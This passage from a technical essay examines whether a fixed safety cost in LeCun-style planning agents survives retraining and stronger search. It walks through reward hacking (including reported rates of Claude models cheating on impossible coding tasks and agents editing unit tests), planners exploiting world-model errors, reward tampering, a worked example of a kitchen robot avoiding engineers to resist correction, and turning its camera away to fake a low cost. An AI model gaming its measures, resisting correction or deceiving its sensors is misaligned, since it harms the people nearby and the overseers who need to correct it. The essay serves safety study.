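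Experiments with agents are closer to LeCun's design. *R3L* (2024) reports that encoders trained from different random starting points learn different latent states, so a controller trained with one encoder cannot run on another without adaptation. Training from a new starting point is a harsher test than continuing to train the same encoder, but it resembles replacing the whole world model.

None of these experiments tested a frozen safety cost inside a planner. Engineers could test one by freezing a blade term, retraining the world model on new video several times, and counting how often the robot still takes the longer route around people.

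### When the new model has no counterpart for the old concept

Retraining may change the model's ontology, the set of things it represents as existing, as well as how it arranges information. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

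He proposes to translate the goal with a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. Because a new state may resemble several old ones, φ gives a probability for each. If C is the old cost, the cost of a new state s is the average

$$C_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_k \varphi_k(s)\, C(k)$$

over the old states k. To find φ, he also uses a second map in the other direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. For every action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model. The two models should also agree on what the agent will sense. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the mismatch.

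His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal therefore still referred to the right-hand end.

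The corridor was an easy case because the agent could recognise the goal's location by sight. If the goal had been the old second square, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the new second one, and the method gives no way to tell whether the agent's designers would have agreed. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, stated the problem more generally in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they infer, such as whether a smiling person is happy, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. Those things are variables in their own model of the world, and Wentworth asks which variables in another model, if any, correspond to them. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, for example, an AI whose model has no ghosts has no corresponding variable and cannot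 act on that concern.

Retraining the world model could make a kitchen robot's fixed cost ambiguous. Suppose the first model represents a cook and whatever she is holding as a single object, and the blade term in the cost measures the distance from the robot's knife to the nearest such object. The retrained model represents hands, sleeves and tools separately. The engineers now have to decide whether a blade near a loose sleeve, or near a pan in the cook's hand, is near a person. The old cost doesn't settle this because the old model didn't represent these things separately.

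In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the data, and whose concepts fully explain how the parts are related. A concept in one model is guaranteed to be derivable from the concepts in the other only if knowing it makes the two parts independent and each part alone is enough to reveal it. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, because any large chunk of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, one chunk provides no further information about another.

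Such concepts don't always exist, and retraining usually changes a model's predictions too, so a robot's engineers could not rely on the theorem directly. It still suggests that a cost is more likely to keep its meaning if it depends on something with several observable signs. A cook's presence shows in her hands, legs and voice, so most good models of a kitchen will probably represent it. A sore back she is hiding may leave hardly any trace, so models are less likely to represent it.

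Wentworth and Lorell also point out that different minds and networks often arrive at similar concepts in practice. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in separately trained JEPAs. When two networks saw the same objects from angles 160 degrees apart, a linear map from one network's latent states explained 89% of the variation in the other's. They report 87% in one comparison and 49% in another for the varied photographs of ImageNet.

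### What each remedy gives up

Engineers could freeze the encoder once they have installed the cost. The predictor could keep learning, because it would learn to predict the frozen encoder's output and so stay in the same coordinates. But the robot could no longer learn to see new things, so if the encoder cannot distinguish a white ceramic knife from a spatula, later experience will not correct that.

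Designers could instead freeze a copy of the encoder for the cost alone and let the rest of the agent learn. The copy takes camera images as input, and LeCun's world model does not produce images of predicted futures, so the copy would need its own predictor. The robot would then have to run two world models, and its guardrail would still depend on the older one, which has had less training.

A cost computed directly from raw sensor readings doesn't depend on the encoder. A reading from a battery gauge or force sensor means the same thing whatever the world model learns. But to plan, the robot has to predict future readings, so engineers must train a small network to estimate them from a latent state. Each update to the world model makes this network out of date, but the robot can retrain it without human labels by using the actual sensor readings as training targets. Low charge and excessive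 force are therefore good candidates for hardwired costs.

De Blanc rejects goals defined only by an agent's inputs, because designers care about changes in the world and any signal is only a proxy for them. Wentworth makes a similar point with the example of a grimace that looks like a smile.

Re-anchoring the cost after each update would let the whole world model keep learning. Engineers could pass the same recordings through the old and new encoders and fit a matrix A that converts each new latent state z into the corresponding old one. The frozen cost would then take Az as its input. This is de Blanc's translation with a map fitted to data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that such maps, fitted without labels, often repaired probes in language models, though it counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised AUC above 0.70.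 In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), a fitted map let controllers for a simulated racing car work with encoders from other agents.

The drawback is that the cost is no longer fixed in the sense LeCun intended, because training now determines A. A bad A can disable the blade term as completely as a weight of zero. Engineers would have to protect A as carefully as the cost itself and check the resulting scores, including their size, against labelled scenes. The planner may also imagine unfamiliar situations that the recordings don't cover. Concepts that depend on social judgement may be the hardest to transfer. When *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between language models using unlabelled text, the results were worse for sycophancy, partly because the labels disagreed.

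Another option is to train the world model to keep certain facts easy to find. Dingeto added small prediction tasks to a language model's training so that a simple probe could still recover chosen facts. For 64 chosen words, the effect on the model's ordinary performance was too small to distinguish from zero. But once the extra training stopped, the facts became harder to recover within a few hundred steps. A robot would therefore need correct labels for the distance between blades and people for as long as it kept learning.

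In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Roman Leventov suggested slowing the world model's learning. He regards "immutable" as one end of a scale, since engineers revise even a fixed cost between versions of an AI. The upper levels of the world model could learn so slowly that they hardly changed within a version, giving the critic, the engineers' tools and people's understanding of the machine time to keep up. He thinks people may need at least five years to adjust to a new kind of mind. But a robot that learned this slowly would lose much of the advantage of learning from experience, at least in its more abstract concepts.

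Slower learning only delays the drift. If the direction that represents a blade near a person turned by one degree a month, the frozen term would lose only about 2% of its signal in the first year. After seven and a half years, the direction would have turned by 90 degrees, and the term would no longer respond to the blade unless engineers had re-anchored it.

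## Does a fixed cost hold up against stronger search?

Even if engineers fix the drift, so that the kitchen robot's blade term always reads the right part of the latent state, the predicted costs will still be slightly wrong. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is often one whose cost the world model has underestimated.

If a planner compares equally good plans and each predicted cost contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors average out across the whole set, but the planner picks the plan whose error makes it look best. The best-looking of 10 plans seems about 0.15 better than it is, the best of 1,000 about 0.32, and the best of a million about 0.49.

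This does no harm while the plans really are equally good. It does harm when the errors are larger for the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, the direct route past the cook had a true cost of 14 and the route round the table a cost of 8. Suppose the world model predicts the familiar route round the table exactly, but has rarely seen the robot squeeze past anyone, so its predictions for the direct route have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the planner tries 10 variations of the direct route, the best of them will seem to cost about 10.9, and the robot goes round. If it tries 1,000, the best will seem to cost about 7.5, and the robot squeezes past. Neither the cost function nor the world model has changed. (The example assumes independent errors. Variations on one route usually share much of their error, so a real planner would need more of them.)

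### When a proxy can be hacked

The cost function can also be wrong in itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this danger. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

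J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, an agent that improves its proxy score can never make things worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless here because no room is worth more than another.

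That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen every time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, but the second has the higher true value, at 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help.

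LeCun's planner usually settles on one definite sequence of actions, and the result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. However, the proof constructs this proxy by adjusting the true reward, so it doesn't show a designer who cannot write down the true reward how to build one.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which an agent is reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than some ordinary baseline policy. For the kitchen robot, the baseline might be a machine that copies careful human cooks. Whether a planner would do worse than that depends on how hard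 it searches, which researchers can measure.

### How much search a learned scorer can take

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurement. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because people could not judge enough answers, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in their place. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for about 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

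One of their methods, best-of-n, is close to planning. A language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the chosen answers from ordinary ones, they use a distance d, where

$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. The gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

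where α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how fast its errors take over. More optimisation starts to hurt at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole benefit has gone. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best number of answers to choose from is about 150, and choosing from about 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The researchers guessed the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

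For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the search finds extremely long ones. Purely random errors cannot explain the decline. If true quality and the proxy's error vary independently and follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any apparent advantage is real, and a higher proxy score still predicts a better answer.

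The paper gives the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the winner was "A sponge". With 100, it was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The paper warns that single questions do not follow the average curve. Most people would prefer "A sponge" to the pothole. The curves measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so any gap between the gold model and people's judgments is additional.

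Larger proxies and those trained on more data withstood more optimization before the true score began to fall. The true score of a language model five times as large did not peak at a noticeably shorter distance from the starting model, so using a more capable model did not by itself make the problem worse.

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. In their theoretical model, the true gain can never exceed

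$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in true quality, K is the squared distance d² that the optimiser may travel, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search does not raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. If a thousand comparisons produce a certain gain, doubling that gain takes about a trillion comparisons. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

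These results apply most directly to guardrails that engineers train and then freeze, such as the social score that Byrnes imagined, and much less to a formula such as the distance between a blade and an arm. Gao and colleagues calculate that developers could delay the decline by collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model several times along the way, but LeCun's immutable cost cannot be retrained while the agent is in use.

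### Planning against the world model's mistakes

A correct cost does not protect against a search that can exploit errors in the world model's predictions. In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a learned simulator. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early attempts, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish in mid-air, neither of which works in the real game.

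To make the simulator harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to its predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so anyone who chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked an agent slightly worse than chance. At 0.10, the simulator was broken because its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. At 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the harsher simulator, though its scores varied widely from game to game.

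Surviving is the right objective for this game. The agent failed because it optimised "against the quirks of a neural network" (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

LeCun's agents plan afresh for each task instead of learning one policy in a simulator, but planning can have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, tested planners that follow the slope of the predicted cost, a method his differentiable design makes possible. As such a planner worked on a plan, the predicted distance to the goal shrank, but the true distance hardly did. The cross-entropy method, the sampling search used with V-JEPA 2, showed practically no such gap in the same test.

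Their first remedy was to run the planner's own plans in the true simulator and retrain the world model on what happened. The second was adversarial training. They nudged each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increased the world model's error, and trained the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Slope-following planner | Retrained on its own plans | Trained adversarially | Cross-entropy method |
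|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Cross a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Get past a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reach with an arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training the world model on its own mistakes helped in only one of three tasks. Adversarial training helped in all three, and with it the gradient-based planner matched or beat the sampling method in a tenth of the time. On two tasks with rope and loose grains, the gradient-based planner matched the sampling method or came within a point of it.

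Agrawal and colleagues think adversarial training works by smoothing the predicted cost, which leaves fewer points where it is falsely low for the planner to find. The training assumes that a small nudge doesn't change what happens next. That is usually true of a block on a table, but a blade moved by a centimetre may cut someone. Engineers would therefore have to keep the nudges much smaller near people.

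Closing the gap to the sampling method would not settle the matter, because Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that the sampling method is often unsafe. They let the cross-entropy method search for longer and ran its current plan in the true simulator after every round. In a task where an agent has to go through a door to a target in the next room, the plans succeeded in 56% of cases after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

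They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8%, and it was zero for the maze where Agrawal and colleagues had found no gap. The fault therefore depends on the task and the model, so a planner that passes a test in one setting may still fail in another.

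A smaller experiment found the same pattern, but its evidence is weak. In *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), a planner given 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one point in a task succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. Both additional failures came from a single scene.

Tian and colleagues tried to recognise bad plans before a robot carried them out, using several scores based on the model's own predictions. The best score told failing plans from working ones with an AUC of only 0.63. The search had selected the plans because their predicted outcomes looked right. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the losses in the two-room task from 52% to 37%, but lowered overall success in two other tasks.

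A different check worked better. It uses a small network to estimate how much movement took place between two successive predicted states, and penalises the plan if its actions add up to a different amount. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty on disagreement between several predictors, the idea behind one of the safety filters described earlier. But the planner minimises this penalty too, and doubling the length of the search cut success with the check from 76% to 65%.

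Replanning makes up for many bad plans. In the two-room task, the agent's success rate rose to 88% when it kept each search short and could plan a second time. Replanning helps when a robot can reverse its mistake, such as by picking up a dropped cube, but it can't undo the injury if the first plan cuts a cook.

None of these planners had a guardrail term, so nobody has yet measured how search affects one. The blade term would take its input from the same kind of predictions. It is zero when the blade is far from everyone and can't go lower, so the planner benefits from an error only when the true cost is high and the predicted cost is too low, which is when people need the term to work.

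LeCun's hierarchical planning may add another place where such errors can occur. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes earlier work on a two-level world model in which the search exploited the upper level's predictions. The upper level might assign a low cost to a plan to "be at the board" that the lower level has no safe way to carry out.

### What happened as agents became more capable

More search is one way to make an agent stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied several others, including network size and training length. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. Five of the nine led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly as the network grew.

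In the clearest case, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone and used the average speed of traffic as the proxy. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, because the many cars already on the motorway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car made no progress.

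In the traffic simulation, giving an agent finer control over its acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy score stayed about the same. More accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic simulation.

The agents were small and date from 2022, and four of the nine proxies did no damage. The sudden drops still matter for LeCun's plan to correct the guardrails while machines are weak, because an engineer who had tested only the small networks would have approved average speed as an objective.

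Language models that write code now face a similar fixed measure, because developers often judge a program by unit tests, short checks that the code either passes or fails. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of agents that changed the tests to get better results. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on impossible coding problems, where an agent can succeed only by cheating. Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases, and in 20% when its instructions warned against it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45% of cases without the warning and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 24%, both without a warning.

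The newer model cheated less than all its predecessors, which counts against any simple rule that more capable systems exploit their measures more. It also shows that training can reduce cheating without replacing the tests. But a plain instruction still failed in one in five cases. Most real tasks have an honest solution, so these rates do not measure how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

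Results like these apply only partly to LeCun's design. A training reward shapes a policy, and the finished agent then acts without using that reward. A language model may therefore cheat on a new test because cheating was rewarded in training, even if nobody rewards it now. LeCun's planner has no such habit and will exploit a loophole only if doing so lowers the cost of the plan it is considering.

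In other ways, a planner is riskier than an agent in training. An agent in training has to discover by trial and error how to game its reward, usually where developers can see the attempt and change the reward. A planner can find a way to game its cost by searching its world model, then try it for the first time after deployment, for example in someone's kitchen. It can also choose a plan because the model wrongly predicts a low cost, whereas an agent trained in the real environment gets no reward for a plan that doesn't work. The best-of-n curves and the planning experiments are better evidence about LeCun's agent than the traffic simulation or the coding tests, because in those the search happens when the system chooses what to do, as it does in his agent.

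### Errors that a better world model cannot shrink

LeCun could reply that immature world models cause all this, and in the two-room task he would have a strong case. Tian and colleagues traced most of the failures to mislabelled training data, in which the agent's recorded position changed by only half as much as its position in the pictures. After they corrected the labels and trained the model further, the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 39% to 82%.

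The ordinary quality checks had not revealed the fault, because the held-back data contained the same wrong labels and the model's prediction error on it looked normal. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) makes the more general point in its title. An average error over recorded situations does not cover the rare plans that a search selects. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a limit on how much a planner can lose, which depends on the world model's error for the worst action and grows in proportion to the number of steps. Halving the average error does not lower that limit if the worst-case error stays the same.

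Other errors are in the cost itself, and better prediction makes them easier to exploit. The blade term, for example, ignores a knife left within a child's reach. A robot with a poor world model may never discover that leaving the knife there saves time, but one with an excellent world model will discover this and reliably leave it there. Similarly, if a frozen social scorer overrates some scene, a better world model helps the planner work out how to bring that scene about.

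Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume an agent that knows exactly how its actions affect the world, and that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Then they ask how much information about people's real preferences the objective must contain for the result to be acceptable. The answer, in bits, is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

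V is the lowest acceptable average of the true reward, and ε is roughly what an agent would achieve by pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want. The quantity p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome chosen in advance, averaged over the environments it might face.

If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective then needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easily manageable, but if p is one in a million billion, it needs 500 terabytes. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how small these quantities are. Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as the complete history of everything the agent will observe, and suggest that a safe objective for a coding agent might require millions or billions of terabytes.

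They assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so learning that it is bad to cut one cook would not help with the next. They also prove a version for outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, where p is the chance of reaching the group. "The knife arrives and nobody gets hurt" is a large group that a competent robot can nearly always reach, so the requirement shrinks to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it, but this assumes that an agent able to deliver the knife safely could also control every other detail of that day.

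The theorem is thus a weak objection to a robot whose actions affect little besides knives and cooks. The objection gets stronger as an agent can affect more things, because more of what people care about then depends on its choices and fewer outcomes can be treated as equally good.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimisation can be useful where full optimisation would be disastrous. However little information designers can supply, some objective, optimised to a limited degree, will do better than an uninformed agent. Engineers can't learn from the proof where that limit lies. Tian and colleagues could place it at 11 rounds of search for one task because they could run every plan in a perfect simulator. There is no such simulator for real cooks, and retraining the world model could move the limit without visibly changing the predicted costs.

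## Would the agent interfere with what the cost measures?

A planner can exploit existing errors in its world model or cost function. It might also create new ones by changing the cost function or its inputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering and distinguish two kinds in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent tampers with the function if it alters the program that computes its score, or the updates its designers send. It tampers with the inputs if it breaks the intended link between the world and what the function receives. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

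The kitchen robot that leaves a knife within a child's reach exploits a badly written cost term without tampering, so no remedy for tampering would prevent it.

### Why a planner would leave its cost function alone

Suppose the kitchen robot could edit its own software and lower the weight on its blade term from 5 to 1. In the example from the first section, the direct route past the cook has a cost of 14 at the present weight, and the route round the table has a cost of 8. The edit would reduce the direct route's cost to 6. A robot that judged the edit by the scores it would later receive would go ahead, because 6 is less than 8. If the robot judges the edit by its present cost function instead, it rejects the edit, because it predicts that the edited robot would squeeze past the cook, and the present function gives that route a cost of 14.

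The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents would try to preserve their utility functions, which are costs with the sign reversed. Everitt and colleagues trace the corresponding design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 proposed that programs able to rewrite themselves should score simulated futures with the reward function they have now. The agent then stops maximising the first of these sums and maximises the second:

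$$\sum_t R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t is the reward function in force at time t, and Θ_k is the reward function in force at time k, when the agent plans.

LeCun's planner already works this way, because it uses its present cost module to evaluate the states it imagines. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the approach elegant and adds that it is easiest to build when the agent knows its own reward function, as an agent with a hardwired cost does. This favours LeCun's design, because safety then depends less on physically protecting the cost module. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely against increasingly capable agents.

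They check the argument with causal influence diagrams. Squares in these diagrams stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the scores it maximises. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a score. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, two kinds of path lead from an action to a later score:

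- action → state of the world → score
- action → reward function → score

Scoring the future with the present function removes the last arrow of the second path. (A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that an agent has one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.)

The result depends on three assumptions. First, the cost function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must carry no information about how the world will change, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Third, the function must score states of the world and not the cost functions the agent will have later. Everitt and colleagues say that many real situations won't fully satisfy all three.

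Some researchers doubt that the argument settles the question. Yampolskiy concludes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

### The reason to resist correction

A longer path remains in the diagram: action → later function → later action → state of the world → score. If someone changes the robot's cost function, the robot will behave differently, and it uses its present function to score the results of that behavior. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its designers from changing the function, as well as to avoid changing it itself.

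Suppose the engineers gave the blade term a weight of 1 by mistake and now want to raise it to 5. The direct route costs 6 under the present function, and the route round the table costs 8. The corrected robot would go round the table, which adds 2 to the cost of each delivery under the present function. Over 100 deliveries the correction adds 200, so a planner that predicts this will avoid the engineers if doing so adds less than 200.

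Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to change the function so that it rewards both objects, then collect both. An agent that scores future outcomes with its current reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.

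The designers can remove the agent's incentive to avoid the user by having it plan as if its current function will choose all its later actions, even if that function changes in the meantime. The agent then walks past the user, the user corrects its function, and it gathers diamonds. But the agent also won't protect its function from accidents.

LeCun doesn't say how his agent should treat future changes to its cost. His planner seems to ignore them, because it picks a whole sequence of actions and predicts the results assuming it will carry them out. The critic is more worrying because it learns from the costs that actually followed each state, which depend on what the agent did next, including after a correction. Everitt and colleagues cite evidence that some learning methods that estimate the value of an agent's actual later behaviour account for such changes.

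The critic could bring back the incentive to change the cost function. If engineers installed a more lenient function and left the robot's memory in place, the critic could learn that visits from engineers precede lower costs, and the robot would have a reason to seek such visits. Engineers can prevent this by rescoring the remembered states with the current function before they train the critic.

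### Turning the camera away

Hardwiring the cost does not protect its inputs. Suppose a cook is standing next to the robot's blade, and the blade term adds 10 to the cost for as long as she is there. The robot can step away, which adds 1 for effort, or turn its camera away, which adds 0.1.

| Plan | Effort | Total cost if the function scores predicted percepts | Total cost if the function scores the predicted world |
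|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Step away | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the camera away | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

The robot turns the camera if the cost function scores what the camera will show, but steps away if the function scores the predicted world, including the hidden cook. Judging plans by the present function doesn't change this, because neither plan alters the function.

Ring and Orseau described the general version of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and its surroundings that runs a program the agent writes and can replace anything the agent observes. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

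A reinforcement learning agent programs the box to show the highest possible reward, which is 1. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box no later than when its confidence that the box exists passes

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

That is 67% when r̄ is 0.5 and 91% when r̄ is 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs stronger evidence. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to make the goal appear achieved, and an agent that tries to predict its observations uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge about its environment has no lasting use for the box, because the box would cut it off from new information.

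The reinforcement learning agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it doesn't have to blind itself completely. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, they found that this agent could behave exactly like one whose only purpose was to survive, because it had to survive to keep receiving the maximum reward.

LeCun's curiosity terms make his agent somewhat like the knowledge-seeking one, but curiosity is one term among many, and the agent would learn little from watching a cook who is standing still. The agent gets more protection from using the same perception for its planner and its cost. A robot that turns its camera away from the cook also stops seeing the counter it has to reach. Everitt and colleagues note that sharing observations in this way discourages tampering, and that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the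 reward function has its own sensor.

### Costs that depend on the modelled world

One answer is to score the agent's whole history instead of only its latest observation. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described agents that apply their own utility function to everything they have observed and done. Such a function could penalise the robot for turning its camera just after a cook came into view. Everitt and colleagues argue that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour does the task reliably, but the function in their argument rewards the agent for following that rule. In their grid world, it gives the agent points for taking one step up, moving right and stopping, and engineers who could write such a function could program the behaviour directly.

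*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes instead to compute utility from the agent's learned model of its environment. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and infers that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

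He then works through a toy world with three on-off variables that follow a rule 99% of the time. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but that would make its guesses worse, so it doesn't. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the more general point that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the true inner state of the world, but does have one if its utility equals the reward it receives.

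Hibbard acknowledges limits to his argument, which rests on examples rather than a general proof. If the world were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing the world. The designers also have to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model that doesn't exist yet. And the model has to be right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

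His toy agent also scores points for being right, which a safety cost doesn't reward. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a cook is standing where the robot can't see her. Her presence would cost 10, and stepping away costs 1, as before. If the cost is proportional to the probability that she is there, staying put without looking costs 3, so the robot would step away for 1. If it looks first, it has to step away only 30% of the time, which lowers the average cost to 0.3.

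Now suppose the term counts only people whose probability of being present is at least 50% according to the world model. Without looking, the robot's estimate stays at 30%, so its cost is zero. Looking would still have an expected cost of 0.3, so the robot doesn't look. Engineers who want the robot to check for people should therefore avoid cost terms and hard limits that ignore anyone the robot isn't sure is there.

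Scoring the modelled world also means that retraining the world model can change what a fixed cost function rewards. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist retraining, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Engineers need to re-anchor the cost after each update anyway to keep its meaning, and doing so removes that reason as long as the agent expects it.

### Which version LeCun describes

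LeCun's paper supports scoring the predicted world, because its intrinsic cost takes latent states as input rather than camera images. Its world model also estimates what perception doesn't provide, with help from the short-term memory. A cook behind the robot should therefore still be represented in the latent state, and the robot should step away.

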